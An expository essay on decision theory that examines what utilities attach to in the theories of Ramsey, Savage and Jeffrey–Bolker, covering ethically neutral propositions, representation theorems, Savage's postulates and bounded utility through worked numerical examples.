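# Utility over an agent's own propositions in Savage and Jeffrey–Bolker decision theory

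## What a utility can be attached to

Decision theory studies how an agent's beliefs and desires together make some choices more reasonable than others. Its standard form, expected utility theory, represents beliefs with probabilities and desires with utilities. A utility is a number that measures how much the agent wants something. The central rule, in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer the option with the greatest expected desirability. Wanting here covers every motive, selfish or not. The lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* mention a soldier who knowingly chooses a painful death to save her comrades. Her utility for that outcome is higher than her utility for surviving without them, regardless of her own pleasure or welfare.

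Theorists disagree about what a utility is attached to. It might be attached to a complete possible history of the universe, an experience the agent has, or any statement the agent can consider.

In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagined a person who is about to go on a picnic and can afford a bathing suit or a tennis racket, but not both. On Savage's account, value attaches to what happens to the person afterwards, such as "a refreshing swim with friends" or sitting on a hot beach with a new racket while the friends swim. Owning the suit has no fixed value, because the suit is worth having only if the picnic is near water.

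Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, raised the same question about the swim. A swimmer might get cramp, so how much a person wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. Swimming and getting cramp has no fixed value either, because a swimmer with cramp might drown, and how bad the cramp seems to her depends on how likely she thinks drowning is. The same reasoning can be repeated for further outcomes. Broome grants that in a practical problem one can often draw a workable line between uncertain prospects and outcomes that have value in their own right. The objection is that nobody can defend the line in principle. He calls this objection strong but not necessarily conclusive, since the regress could plausibly stop at complete possible worlds.

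### Propositions and worlds

People rarely want things as such. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of someone who wants tea. She wants to drink it, and a certificate of ownership for a cup of tea in a locked safe would not satisfy her. The same notes describe Emily, who hesitates between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. If her utilities attach to mugs, her behaviour makes no sense, because she should have taken the pound if the mugs had equal utility and should not have hesitated if they didn't. Her behaviour makes sense if utilities can attach to propositions such as "I give up a mug that I already own".

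A proposition is something that can be true or false and that the agent can entertain, such as "I give up a mug that I already own". It may leave most things undescribed, as "I have a refreshing swim with friends" does. A world is a complete way things could be, and it settles every proposition under consideration. Broome follows the common practice of modelling a proposition as the set of worlds in which it is true. "A and B" is then the overlap of two sets, "A or B" is their union, and "not A" is everything outside A. A collection of propositions closed under "and", "or" and "not" is a Boolean algebra. On this model "I swim" and "I swim and get cramp, or I swim and don't" are the same set, so they cannot differ in utility.

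Suppose only two propositions matter, "I swim" and "I get cramp". Because I can also get cramp on the beach, all four combinations of true and false are possible, and each is a world. The numbers here are invented.

| World | Probability | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Swim, no cramp | 0.45 | 10 |
| Swim, cramp | 0.05 | −20 |
| No swim, no cramp | 0.48 | 0 |
| No swim, cramp | 0.02 | −5 |

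A set of four worlds has sixteen subsets, including the empty set (the contradiction) and the full set (the tautology), so this algebra has sixteen propositions. The four propositions that contain exactly one world are its atoms, which are possible propositions that cannot be made more specific with the available vocabulary.

A probability measure assigns each proposition a number from 0 to 1, assigns the tautology 1, and is additive over mutually exclusive propositions. The probability of swimming is therefore 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5. The conditional probability of cramp given a swim is the probability of swimming with cramp divided by the probability of swimming, 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1. An expectation is an average of values weighted by their probabilities. Given that the agent swims, the expected value is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. Given that she stays on the beach, where the chance of cramp is 0.04,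 it is 0.96 × 0 + 0.04 × (−5) = −0.2, so she prefers to swim.

Now she hears that the water is very cold, and her conditional probability of cramp given a swim rises to 0.4. The expected value of swimming becomes 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she would rather stay where she is. The values in the last column of the table have not changed. The value she places on a swim depends on what she believes as well as what she wants, unlike the value she places on a fully described swim.

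The values in the last column can be broken down further. Adding a third proposition, "I drown", splits the world "swim, cramp" into two. If she puts the chance of drowning, given a swim with cramp, at 1 in 100, the value of drowning at −1,010 and the value of a painful but survivable cramp at −10, the expectation is 0.01 × (−1,010) + 0.99 × (−10) = −20. The −20 in the table was therefore an average over possibilities that the table did not distinguish. Any other row can be split in the same way, as long as there are further propositions to add.

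An algebra is atomless if, for every possible proposition in it, it also contains a more specific possible proposition. Broome points out that such an algebra cannot contain a set with just one world, so it contains no proposition whose utility is independent of the agent's probabilities. Atomlessness is a substantial assumption, and only some of the theories below make it.

### Preference, and how far it fixes a utility

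The values used so far usually come from preferences. A preference ordering on a set of options is complete if the agent can rank any two of them (ties allowed). It is transitive if, whenever the agent ranks B at least as high as A and C at least as high as B, the agent also ranks C at least as high as A. Transitivity is easier to defend than completeness. Someone who trades A for B, then B for C, and then pays to get from C back to A ends up with the original option and less money. Completeness is less plausible when the options are very different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that an agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty.

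Many economists identify a preference with a disposition to choose. Completeness then follows almost automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgment that one option is better than another, and hold that this judgment explains the choice.

A ranking of worlds is not enough to calculate expected utilities. Replacing −20 with −200 in the original swim example leaves the order of the four worlds unchanged, but lowers the expected value of swimming from 7 to −11 and reverses the advice. The calculation also requires the sizes of the gaps between worlds, which preferences between gambles can reveal. Suppose a person prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, and ranks lotteries by their expected utility. If she is indifferent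 between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. Bangkok is therefore 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, and 4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5.

No pair of endpoints fits her preferences better than another, just as Celsius fits the weather no better than Fahrenheit. In this sense, preferences fix a utility only up to a choice of zero and unit. In the swim example, we can double every value and add 30. Swimming then has a utility of 44 and staying on the beach 29.6, so their order is unchanged. For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared between people. Two people can share every preference about these holidays even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would find it merely the least bad option.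 In Jeffrey–Bolker theory, preferences fix utility somewhat less tightly than this, and they may not fix the probabilities uniquely either.

### Two ways to read a representation theorem

The holiday calculation assumed that the person ranks lotteries by expected utility. A representation theorem makes this assumption unnecessary. It shows that if an agent's preferences obey certain axioms, such as completeness, transitivity and some more technical ones, then there are probabilities and utilities whose expected utilities rank the options exactly as the agent does. Frank Ramsey sketched the first such theorem in 1926. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a simpler one in 1944 for gambles with known chances, and Savage and Bolker later proved their own.

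What we can learn about an agent from a representation theorem depends on whether her preferences or her probabilities and utilities come first. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) describes the orthodox view, on which preferences are basic and probabilities and utilities are constructed mathematically from them. A utility is then a summary of preferences. An agent who has utilities can't fail to maximize their expectation, because numbers that didn't fit her preferences wouldn't be her utilities. On what Easwaran calls the naive view, the agent starts with degrees of belief and desire, which explain her preferences or give her reasons to change them. He develops a version of decision theory on this view, in which probabilities and utilities come first and generate requirements on preference.

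Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, argue that representation theorems are a poor foundation for decision theory on any reading. A theorem shows that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility, not that she actually does so. For example, one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. Similarly, if Sherlock Holmes obeys all the axioms and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires but keeps his own old preferences, the theorem yields the same probabilities and utilities as before, even though they no longer match his beliefs and desires.

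Meacham and Weisberg think that both ways of closing the gap between the theorem's numbers and people's real degrees of belief and desire fail. The first is to claim that they match as a matter of fact. The psychological evidence is against this: people systematically violate the axioms, and rival theories predict their choices better. The second is to define "utility" as whatever number the theorem delivers. This makes the claim true by definition, but it is then unclear why anyone should care about utilities in this sense, and the advice to maximize them is empty because anyone who has them already does. The gap also undermines the argument that rational people ought to maximize expected utility. If Jones wants nothing more than to drink the whisky in front of him but pours it down the sink, the theorem gives no grounds for criticizing him, so long as his behaviour fits that of an imaginary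 puritan who maximizes expected utility.

They propose, more modestly, that degrees of belief and desire are theoretical notions that start from ordinary confidence and wanting, and that psychology will have to refine them. They think the norms of decision theory need the same kind of defence as norms in ethics, which comes from weighing principles against judgments about cases. The objection seems right about what the theorems cannot prove. But it does less damage to the use of the axioms that Savage put first, which was checking his own decisions for consistency. That use only requires the axioms to be good rules for preferences, whether or not the resulting numbers describe a state of mind.

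What can have a utility depends on which reading one adopts. If utilities only summarize preferences, they belong to whatever the preference ordering ranks, which depends on what comparisons one can reasonably ask an agent to make. If utilities are attitudes, what can have one depends on what an agent can think about and want.

### The candidates

- Ramsey assigned utilities in the first place to complete worlds, and measured them with bets on propositions that make no difference to the agent in themselves.
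- Savage assigned them to consequences, meaning anything that may happen to the person, and defined an act as a function from states of the world to consequences.
- The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, using axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, assigned them to any proposition the agent can entertain except a contradiction, so that acts, events and outcomes all appear in one ranking.
- On the view that the researcher Abram Demski has named reductive utility, a utility is a computable function of complete physical states of the universe.
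- Another approach starts from basic desires, such as the desire to be free from pain, which a person has for their own sake, and derives the value of everything else from these and from beliefs.

The main disagreement is over whether some objects of preference must be fundamental. *A reason-based theory of rational choice* (2013) describes the usual picture, in which preferences over worlds or fully specified outcomes are fundamental and do not depend on the agent's beliefs, while preferences over uncertain prospects are derived and do depend on them. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory has no fundamental propositions. It is disputed whether the theory dispenses with the values of worlds or only leaves them out of the notation.

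A second disagreement is about computation. An agent that cannot work out the value of a single complete world might still be able to say how much it wants a swim. A third is about which options an agent has to rank. Savage's theory requires preferences over every assignment of consequences to states, including Broome's example of a gamble in which a coin toss brings fine weather tomorrow. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* objects that this forces agents to rank acts that are clearly impossible. Jeffrey's agent keeps her actual beliefs about what causes what, but her own acts are then among the propositions she assigns probabilities to. Not everyone accepts that a person deciding what to do should have probabilities for doing it.

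An agent can also acquire new concepts. A swimmer who has never heard of rip currents can have a definite view of how much she wants to swim. When she learns what a rip current is, she gains a new proposition to consider as well as some evidence, and it is far from obvious which of her existing probabilities and utilities should change.

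## Ramsey: measuring the value of whole worlds with ethically neutral propositions

Frank Ramsey needed a theory of utility because he wanted to measure belief. In "Truth and Probability", written in 1926 and published posthumously in 1931, he argued that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief. To make that case, he had to explain what it means to believe something to degree two thirds, and he thought the phrase had no precise meaning without a way to measure the degree.

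Ramsey took the degree of a belief to be the extent to which a person is prepared to act on it. He rejected measuring it by the strength of a feeling of conviction, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take for granted, which are the things they believe most firmly. Suppes (2006), in *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief*, thinks Ramsey dismissed feelings too quickly, since in 1921 Norbert Wiener had published a theory for measuring sensations such as loudness. But others still defend the idea that choices reveal what degrees of belief are. Edward Elliott, in *The Measurement of Subjective Probability*, prefers it to accounts that explain numerical degrees of belief by relations among beliefs alone.

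The traditional way to measure a belief is to find the lowest odds at which someone will bet on it. Ramsey thought this was basically sound but inexact. An extra pound matters less to some people than to others, some people enjoy or dislike betting itself, and the offer of a bet may change the person's opinion. Choices also reflect both beliefs and desires, so a farmer who refuses a bet on rain may think rain is unlikely or may not care much about the prize.

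Ramsey's solution was to find a proposition that the agent considers equally likely to be true or false, use it to measure how much she values different outcomes, and then use those values to measure her other beliefs. He assumed that people choose the option with the greatest expected value, given their own beliefs and values. He knew this was false as a general account of psychology, but compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful although it is false.

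### Finding an even chance

Ramsey asks us to imagine that we have the power of the Almighty and have convinced the agent of it. We can then let her choose between any possible worlds, and her choices rank them. We can also offer her a gamble such as "α if p, β if not", where α and β are worlds and p is a proposition. If she believes p to degree m, and p makes no difference to how good α and β are, this gamble is worth mα + (1 − m)β to her, where α and β now stand for the values of the worlds.

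Suppose that she prefers α to β, but is indifferent between "α if p, β if not" and "β if p, α if not". Then

mα + (1 − m)β = mβ + (1 − m)α,

which rearranges to (2m − 1)(α − β) = 0. Since α and β differ in value, m must be ½. We have learned one of her degrees of belief without knowing how much she values either world.

This inference fails if p affects how good the outcomes are. Suppose p is "it rains tomorrow", and the farmer would rather visit her sister than stay at home. Visiting is better than staying by 1 unit if it rains and by 4 units if it is dry, because then they can sit in the garden. If her degree of belief in rain is 0.8, "visit if it rains, stay if not" is better by 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 than staying at home whatever the weather. "Stay if it rains, visit if not" is better by 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. She is therefore indifferent between the two gambles, and an observer who applied the formula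 would wrongly conclude that she gives rain an even chance.

Ramsey avoids this by requiring p to be ethically neutral, a term that has nothing to do with morality here. His definition assumes that every proposition is built from atomic propositions, each of which can be true or false independently of the others. Unlike two different atoms of an algebra, two atomic propositions can both be true. An atomic proposition is ethically neutral for an agent if she values equally any two worlds that differ only in whether it is true. A compound proposition is ethically neutral if all its atomic parts are. The usual example is the toss of a coin on which nothing depends.

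### From an even chance to utilities and beliefs

Let h be an ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree ½, such as "the coin lands heads". If she is indifferent between "α if h, δ if not" and "β if h, γ if not", then

½α + ½δ = ½β + ½γ, and so α − β = γ − δ.

In other words, getting α instead of β on heads exactly makes up for getting δ instead of γ on tails. This defines what it means for two differences in value to be equal, which a ranking of worlds alone does not.

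We can now construct a scale by giving the value 1 to one world with a good harvest and the value 0 to one with a failed harvest. If the farmer is indifferent between a third world for certain and a coin toss between these two, the third world has the value 0.5. A world that she finds as good as a coin toss between the worlds at 0.5 and 0 has the value 0.25, and we can continue this way to make the scale as fine as we like. To go above 1, we find a world for which a coin toss between it and the failed harvest is as good as the good harvest, and give it the value 2. As on the holiday scale, the zero and the unit are arbitrary.

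Now take any proposition p that the agent is unsure about. Suppose that she is indifferent between α for certain and "β if p, γ if not", where β and γ differ in value, p is true in β, and p is false in γ. If m is her degree of belief in p, then

α = mβ + (1 − m)γ = γ + m(β − γ),

and therefore

m = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

For example, let p be "it rains tomorrow", let β be a rainy world with value 1, and let γ be a dry world with value 0. If the farmer finds the gamble exactly as good as a world with value 0.25, her degree of belief in rain is 0.25. If we multiply the values by 20 and add 10, the three worlds have values 15, 30 and 10, and the ratio is still (15 − 10) / (30 − 10) = 0.25, so her degree of belief doesn't depend on our choice of zero and unit.

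The ratio should not depend on our choice of worlds either. If the rainy world has value 0.75 and the dry world 0.25, Ramsey has to assume that the farmer finds the gamble exactly as good as a world of value 0.375, since (0.375 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) is also 0.25. He does not have to assume at this stage that rain is ethically neutral, because the value of the rainy world, β, already includes any desire she has for rain.

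Ramsey then defined conditional degrees of belief with more complicated gambles, and used them to argue that degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. This argument is weaker than it looks because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* point out, the formula for m presupposes that the agent's degrees of belief in p and in not-p add up to 1. Bradley (2004), in *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, also notes that Ramsey hardly argues for the assumption that people maximize expected value, on which everything else depends.

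### What the axioms do

The procedure only works if the agent's preferences fit together in the right way. Ramsey listed eight axioms and claimed, without giving a full proof, that they guarantee a utility scale. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, sets them out:

- There is at least one ethically neutral proposition that the agent believes to degree ½.
- It does not matter which such proposition we use, and equal differences go in the same direction. If α − β equals γ − δ, then she prefers α to β exactly when she prefers γ to δ.
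- Indifference is transitive.
- Equality of differences is transitive.
- For any three worlds, there is a fourth that makes the difference between the first and the fourth equal to that between the second and the third.
- Any two worlds have a world halfway between them in value.
- An axiom of continuity, which Ramsey states so briefly that its meaning is uncertain. It may require that every gamble is exactly as good as some world.
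- An Archimedean axiom, which rules out worlds that are infinitely better or worse than others.

The axiom about halfway points requires infinitely many worlds, since one can always halve the remaining gap.

Bradley argues that the key to the theorem is a theory of measurement that goes back to Otto Hölder. Suppose an instrument can only compare the gaps between points on a line, showing which of any two is larger. Hölder's theory gives conditions under which we can assign numbers to the points so that the larger gap always has the larger numerical difference. The comparisons have to be complete and transitive, adjacent gaps have to add up properly, there have to be enough points to copy one gap next to another, and no gap can be infinitely larger than another. If these conditions hold, the numbers are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit.

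In Ramsey's construction, the points are worlds, and he measures their value by the agent's preferences between gambles on an even chance. Most of his axioms ensure that these preferences meet Hölder's conditions. Bradley thinks Ramsey would have known Hölder's work. Suppes finds this unlikely, and complains that Ramsey paid too little attention to anyone outside Cambridge.

Bradley points out that few people would accept Ramsey's axioms as rules of rational preference unless they already believed in expected utility. The transitivity of equal differences, for instance, seems to have no justification except that it makes the differences measurable. The axioms are much more plausible as conditions for measuring belief and desire, because they specify exactly what must be true of a person's preferences for her choices to determine the measurements.

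### Whole worlds have the values

Ramsey assigns value to whole worlds and uses propositions such as "the coin lands heads" only to measure that value. He doesn't define a utility for "it rains tomorrow", although one could average the values of the worlds in which it rains, weighted by the agent's degrees of belief. Elliott observes that Ramsey's axioms don't guarantee that an agent's preferences between propositions would agree with such averages.

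However, the method doesn't quite work with complete worlds. To test whether p has an even chance, we need α as the outcome both when p is true and when p is false. A complete world settles whether p is true, so it can occur in only one of these cases. Ramsey noticed this and said in a footnote that the worlds must be undefined enough to be compatible with both p and not-p. Elliott calls a world with one fact left out in this way a near-world. A near-world is a proposition, though an extremely detailed one.

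Bradley moves further away from complete worlds by suggesting that we read Ramsey's worlds as propositions that settle everything the agent cares about. To prove that degrees of belief are additive, Ramsey assumes that for any value and any p, there is a world with that value in which p is true and another in which p is false. Bradley says this assumption contradicts the rest of the theory. He replaces it with a principle he calls conditionalism, which says that however good or bad something is on average, there are imaginable circumstances in which it isn't. More precisely, for any propositions P and Q, there is some R such that "P and R" is exactly as good as Q.

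Unless the agent is indifferent between all propositions, conditionalism implies that none of them is a complete world. Suppose P were a complete world. Adding R would either leave P unchanged or contradict it, so "P and R" could never be as good as some better Q. Bradley's repair therefore keeps Ramsey's method of measurement but no longer applies it to complete worlds, whose value Ramsey set out to measure.

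### Whether anything is ethically neutral

The philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel doubted that ethically neutral propositions exist. He didn't care whether the politician Dan Quayle had an even number of hairs on his head, but in some possible worlds he had bet money on it and did care. Elliott replies that Sobel overlooks Ramsey's definition, which compares two worlds that differ only in the number of hairs, so the payouts are the same in both. But this reply depends on Ramsey's atomic propositions, which most philosophers no longer believe in.

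Without atomic propositions, the definition has to change. Bradley calls p ethically neutral if, for every proposition q, the agent is indifferent between q, "p and q", and "not-p and q". Elliott gives a simple counterexample to show that a coin toss doesn't meet this condition. Let q be "either the coin lands heads and I receive $100,000, or it doesn't and I get kicked in the shins". Then "heads and q" means that I get the money, and "tails and q" means that I get kicked. One can construct a q like this for any p that is neither certain nor impossible, so no such p is even close to neutral.

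Bradley said that even if no proposition is perfectly neutral, some are good approximations. That defence needs a narrower definition of ethical neutrality, which requires p to be neutral only with respect to the outcomes in the gambles. If those outcomes are all near-worlds, they don't include Elliott's q. Elliott accepts that this blocks the counterexample, but he sees no good reason to believe that most people have ethically neutral propositions even in the narrower sense. Neither rationality nor the assumption that people maximize expected utility requires them.

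If Ramsey's procedure is only meant to measure someone's beliefs approximately, a coin toss in a distant town seems close enough to ethically neutral. But if the procedure is supposed to define what degrees of belief are, an agent to whom every fact mattered a little would have no degrees of belief, which is hard to accept.

Ramsey's assumption is also more modest than Savage's. Savage assumes that the value of every outcome is independent of the state in which it occurs. Bradley gives the counterexample of hot chocolate, which is delightful on a cold evening and sickly on a hot afternoon. Ramsey needs only a few propositions, such as the result of a coin toss, that make no difference to the value of other things.

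### Jeffrey's objection and Bradley's reply

Richard Jeffrey objected to the gambles themselves. Suppose we offer someone sunny weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads and snow if it lands tails. She currently believes that coins have no influence on the weather. To take the offer seriously, she has to believe that we can make the weather depend on the coin, and so we have changed her beliefs in order to measure them. The numbers we get may be partly a product of the measurement. This is awkward for Ramsey, who had criticized ordinary betting because the offer of a bet might change the person's opinion. (Jeffrey's own theory uses Bolker's axioms, which don't require gambles.)

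Bradley replies that the agent only has to tell us which gambles she would prefer if they were reliable, whether or not she believes they are. He distinguishes this from two other ways of measuring belief. One is to ask people to report their degrees of belief as numbers by introspection, which Ramsey thought they couldn't do. The other is to record choices without asking for any reflection, which would work equally well for animals as simple as earthworms. Bradley's method requires language and some self-awareness, because the agent has to judge her own preferences. He thinks Ramsey could accept this, since Ramsey himself said that when we judge how strongly we believe something, we are judging how we would act in hypothetical circumstances.

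This seems to answer the objection as Jeffrey stated it, but it is demanding for the agent, who has to suppose that the coin controls the weather while keeping all her actual degrees of belief, including those about tomorrow's weather. If she starts to wonder what else would be true in a world where coins control the weather, the problem returns. Elliott claims only that the hypothetical reading may help to minimize the changes.

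Elliott distinguishes two questions about measurement, the practical one of how to find out what somebody believes and the abstract one of what the numbers represent. Jeffrey's objection is most damaging to practical measurement. Answering the abstract question doesn't require anyone to offer the farmer a gamble, but she must still have preferences between gambles she considers impossible, and some theorists reject that requirement in Savage's theory too. Bradley's later *A unified Bayesian decision theory* (2007) goes in the opposite direction from Jeffrey. It treats conditional prospects such as "α if p, β if not" as objects of preference in their own right, and derives the main claims of Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey as special cases.

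### Elliott's way around ethical neutrality

Elliott shows that one can keep most of Ramsey's method without assuming that anything is ethically neutral. Ramsey needed neutral propositions because he used the same outcome on both sides of a gamble, whereas Elliott uses different worlds that are equally good.

Suppose that α and α′ are equally good complete worlds, and so are β and β′, but the agent prefers α to β. Suppose also that p is true in α and β′, and false in α′ and β. We now ask her to compare "α if p, β if not" with "β′ if p, α′ if not". Neither gamble requires a world in which p is true to come about when p is false. If she is indifferent between them, and x and y are the values of the better and worse worlds, then

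mx + (1 − m)y = my + (1 − m)x,

so m = ½, as before. Since each world already settles whether p is true, its value includes whatever difference p makes. Even a farmer who longs for rain could use "it rains tomorrow" as her even-chance proposition, provided that she considers rain exactly as likely as not and some dry worlds are as good in her eyes as some rainy ones.

Elliott uses the same trick to compare differences in value, and proves that his nine axioms yield a utility scale that is fixed except for its zero and unit. By also assuming that the choice of worlds doesn't affect the measured degree of belief, he obtains a unique degree of belief for every proposition.

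The most demanding axiom replaces Ramsey's assumption of neutrality. For any two worlds, it requires an even-chance proposition that is true in some world as good as the first and false in some world as good as the second. Elliott supports this with the example of a coin toss long ago and far away that nobody paid attention to. A world in which it landed heads is presumably as good as an otherwise similar world in which it landed tails. He admits that some worlds might have no equals in value, which would make some differences in value impossible to compare, but he expects one could still prove a weaker theorem.

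This improves on Ramsey's assumption, because the coin has to be irrelevant only in some worlds, not in all of them. But the theorem allows an agent to have a higher degree of belief in "it will rain and be windy" than in "it will rain", which the laws of probability forbid. Elliott counts this as an advantage, since ordinary people's beliefs often break those laws. Ramsey, however, was trying to show that the laws of probability are the logic of partial belief, and that would require extra axioms.

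The repaired method is still hard to carry out because it requires preferences between infinitely many worlds, each too detailed for a person to imagine. Elliott shows that the same proof works if the outcomes are propositions instead of worlds, as long as each outcome in a gamble implies the condition under which the agent gets it. The farmer could then compare outcomes she can describe. However, the theorem would not ensure that the value of "it rains tomorrow" is an average of the values of the more specific ways it could rain, so this would have to be a separate requirement.

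## Savage: utility over consequences, and the small-worlds problem

Ramsey's worlds contain everything, including both the weather and what the agent gets out of it. The statistician Leonard Savage separated the two in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He assigned probabilities to states, which the agent does not control, and utilities to consequences, which happen to the agent. His theory was the first after Ramsey's to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences. According to Gaifman and Liu's *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2017), Savage's version made this approach widely known.

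### States, consequences and acts

Savage's example is an omelet. A man's wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl, and he takes over. There is a sixth egg, possibly rotten, which he must either use now or waste. He has three options:

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs destroyed |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
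| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed | Five-egg omelet |

The table's columns are states and its cells are consequences. An act is a row, or more formally a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Two acts with the same consequence in every state count as one act. An event is a set of states, so it has the same role as a proposition in Broome's model.

A state has to describe everything relevant. If the man doesn't know whether the egg is rotten or whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, he needs four states instead of two. Savage deals with later decisions in a similar way. If a ruined omelet would leave the man choosing between toast and a restaurant, then "break it into the bowl" is two acts, "break it into the bowl and have toast if that goes wrong" and "break it into the bowl and go to a restaurant if that goes wrong". In principle the man makes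 a single choice between complete plans.

The theory also requires the agent to rank acts that nobody could perform, such as one that produces a six-egg omelet if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys all the eggs if it is good. Savage needs these acts because he measures belief and value by moving the same consequences from one state to another. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* rejects the requirement to rank them.

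### The postulates

The best-known part of the theory is the sure-thing principle. Savage introduces it with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property shortly before a presidential election. He decides that he would buy it if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win. He should therefore buy it even though he doesn't know who will win.

To turn this into a condition on preferences, Savage considers two acts that have the same consequences if the Democrat wins. They differ only if the Republican wins, so the choice between them should depend only on what happens in that case. If we replace the consequences they share with any others, keeping them the same for both acts, the preference between the acts should not change.

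This is the second of Savage's seven postulates:

1. The person can rank any two acts, and the ranking is transitive.
2. If two acts agree outside some event, the preference between them does not depend on what they agree on.
3. Learning that an event obtains does not change the person's preference between two consequences, unless she regards the event as virtually impossible.
4. If she would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she would make the same choice with any other prize.
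5. She is not indifferent between all consequences.
6. If she prefers one act to another, then for any consequence she can divide the states into events so improbable that she would keep her preference even if either act had that consequence throughout one of them.
7. If she finds one act at least as good as every consequence that a second act could have, she finds it at least as good as the second act. The same holds with "at least as bad".

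The fourth postulate lets us compare probabilities. Savage imagines a person who has just taken a brown egg and a white egg out of the icebox. We ask her to pick one and offer her a dollar if it turns out to be good. We also promise to exchange both eggs for good ones whatever happens, so she has no other interest in which of them is rotten. If she picks the brown egg, she considers it more likely to be good than the white one.

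Let *h* be a better consequence than *g*. An event A is at least as probable for an agent as an event B if she finds "*h* if A, *g* if not" at least as good as "*h* if B, *g* if not". Savage's fourth postulate ensures that this comparison comes out the same whether the prize is a penny or a dollar. Savage admits that a penny may not be worth much thought, so a person might change her mind when the prize goes up, and he handles this by pretending that thinking takes no effort.

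So far we only know which events are more probable than others. The sixth postulate lets us assign numerical probabilities, and Savage supports it with an example about coin tosses. Suppose a person would rather bet on event C than on event B. In a long enough series of tosses, each possible sequence of heads and tails is so improbable that she would still rather bet on C than on "B or this particular sequence". She doesn't have to think the coin is fair.

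From this, Savage proves that she can divide the states into any number of almost equally probable events, meaning that no group of them is more probable than any group with one more member. Suppose she has 1,000 such events, and the largest group that is no more probable than rain contains 312 of them. Her probability of rain is then roughly 0.312, and the estimate improves as the number of events increases. Exactly one probability measure agrees with all her comparisons. Savage requires it to be additive only for finite numbers of events, because he knows of no argument that rationality demands more.

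Once we have the probabilities, an act with finitely many consequences is a lottery with known chances, and we can measure utilities as in the example of the holidays in Cardiff, Bangkok and Amsterdam.

Savage proved that if a person's preferences satisfy his postulates, there is a unique probability measure and a utility function, unique except for the choice of zero and unit, such that she prefers one act to another exactly when the first has greater expected utility. The seventh postulate extends this result to acts with infinitely many consequences.

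### Why utility has to be bounded

The postulates also imply that utility has an upper and a lower limit. Savage did not know this in 1954. In a footnote to the second edition, he reports that he and the decision theorist Peter Fishburn had since discovered it, to his surprise.

To see why, suppose utility had no upper limit. We could then toss a coin until it lands heads, with a consequence worth at least 2 if that happens on the first toss, at least 4 on the second, at least 8 on the third, and so on. The first toss contributes at least ½ × 2 = 1 to the expected utility, the second at least ¼ × 4 = 1, and every later toss also at least 1. This act is therefore better than any single consequence.

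Now we improve the act by replacing the consequence it gives if the first toss lands heads with a better one. By the second and third postulates, the new act is better than the old one. But the old act is better than every consequence the new act could have, so by the seventh postulate the old act is at least as good as the new one, which is a contradiction.

Even without the seventh postulate, no single consequence can be infinitely good or bad. Savage thought this was true to life. He pointed out that nobody who would cross the street to greet a friend treats immediate death as infinitely bad, though people sometimes say it would be for them.

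### The case for Savage's theory

Savage's theory separates what a person believes from what she wants, and shows how we could infer both from her choices. If two people want the same things but disagree about the chance of rain, they will choose differently among bets on rain, and we can work out from their choices how much they disagree. Because Savage assumes that a consequence is equally good in every state, he can begin his measurements with any event, whereas Ramsey needed an ethically neutral proposition.

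The separation also lets people give advice without settling disagreements about probability. If one act has a better consequence than another in every state, everyone who agrees which consequences are better should prefer the first act, whatever they believe about the states. Savage thought this explained why the statistician Abraham Wald and his school considered it important to rule out such inferior acts.

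Savage preferred to study what people would choose because he thought beliefs that showed up only in what people said were irrelevant to a theory of decision. He knew that choices can be hard to interpret. Suppose a hot man prefers a swim to a shower and a shower to a beer. If we offer him all three, he takes the swim. We can no longer find out whether he prefers the shower to the beer by offering him those two, because he would now be choosing between a swim with a shower and a swim with a beer. The statistician W. Allen Wallis suggested asking the man to rank all three, drawing two at random, and giving him whichever he ranked higher. He then has an incentive to rank them truthfully.

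Fishburn called Savage's theory "the most brilliant axiomatic theory of utility ever developed". It derives a unique probability for every event from a ranking of acts, but the derivation assumes that we can detach consequences from states without changing the consequences' value.

### Doing without most constant acts

Savage compares two consequences by comparing constant acts, which have the same consequence in every state. He therefore assumes that every consequence has a constant act. Gaifman and Liu think this is highly counterintuitive. In their example, a traveller chooses to fly to a nearby city instead of taking the train, and finds at the airport that the flight has been cancelled. "Arriving by plane" is a possible consequence of his choice only if the flight leaves, but Savage's theory requires him to evaluate an act by which he arrives by plane whether or not it leaves.

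Gaifman and Liu distinguish this demand from the unlimited logical and computational powers that decision theorists routinely give ideal agents. Those powers only exaggerate abilities people already have. Treating an impossible fantasy the same way as an everyday situation is a different kind of ability, and Gaifman and Liu see no reason to require it.

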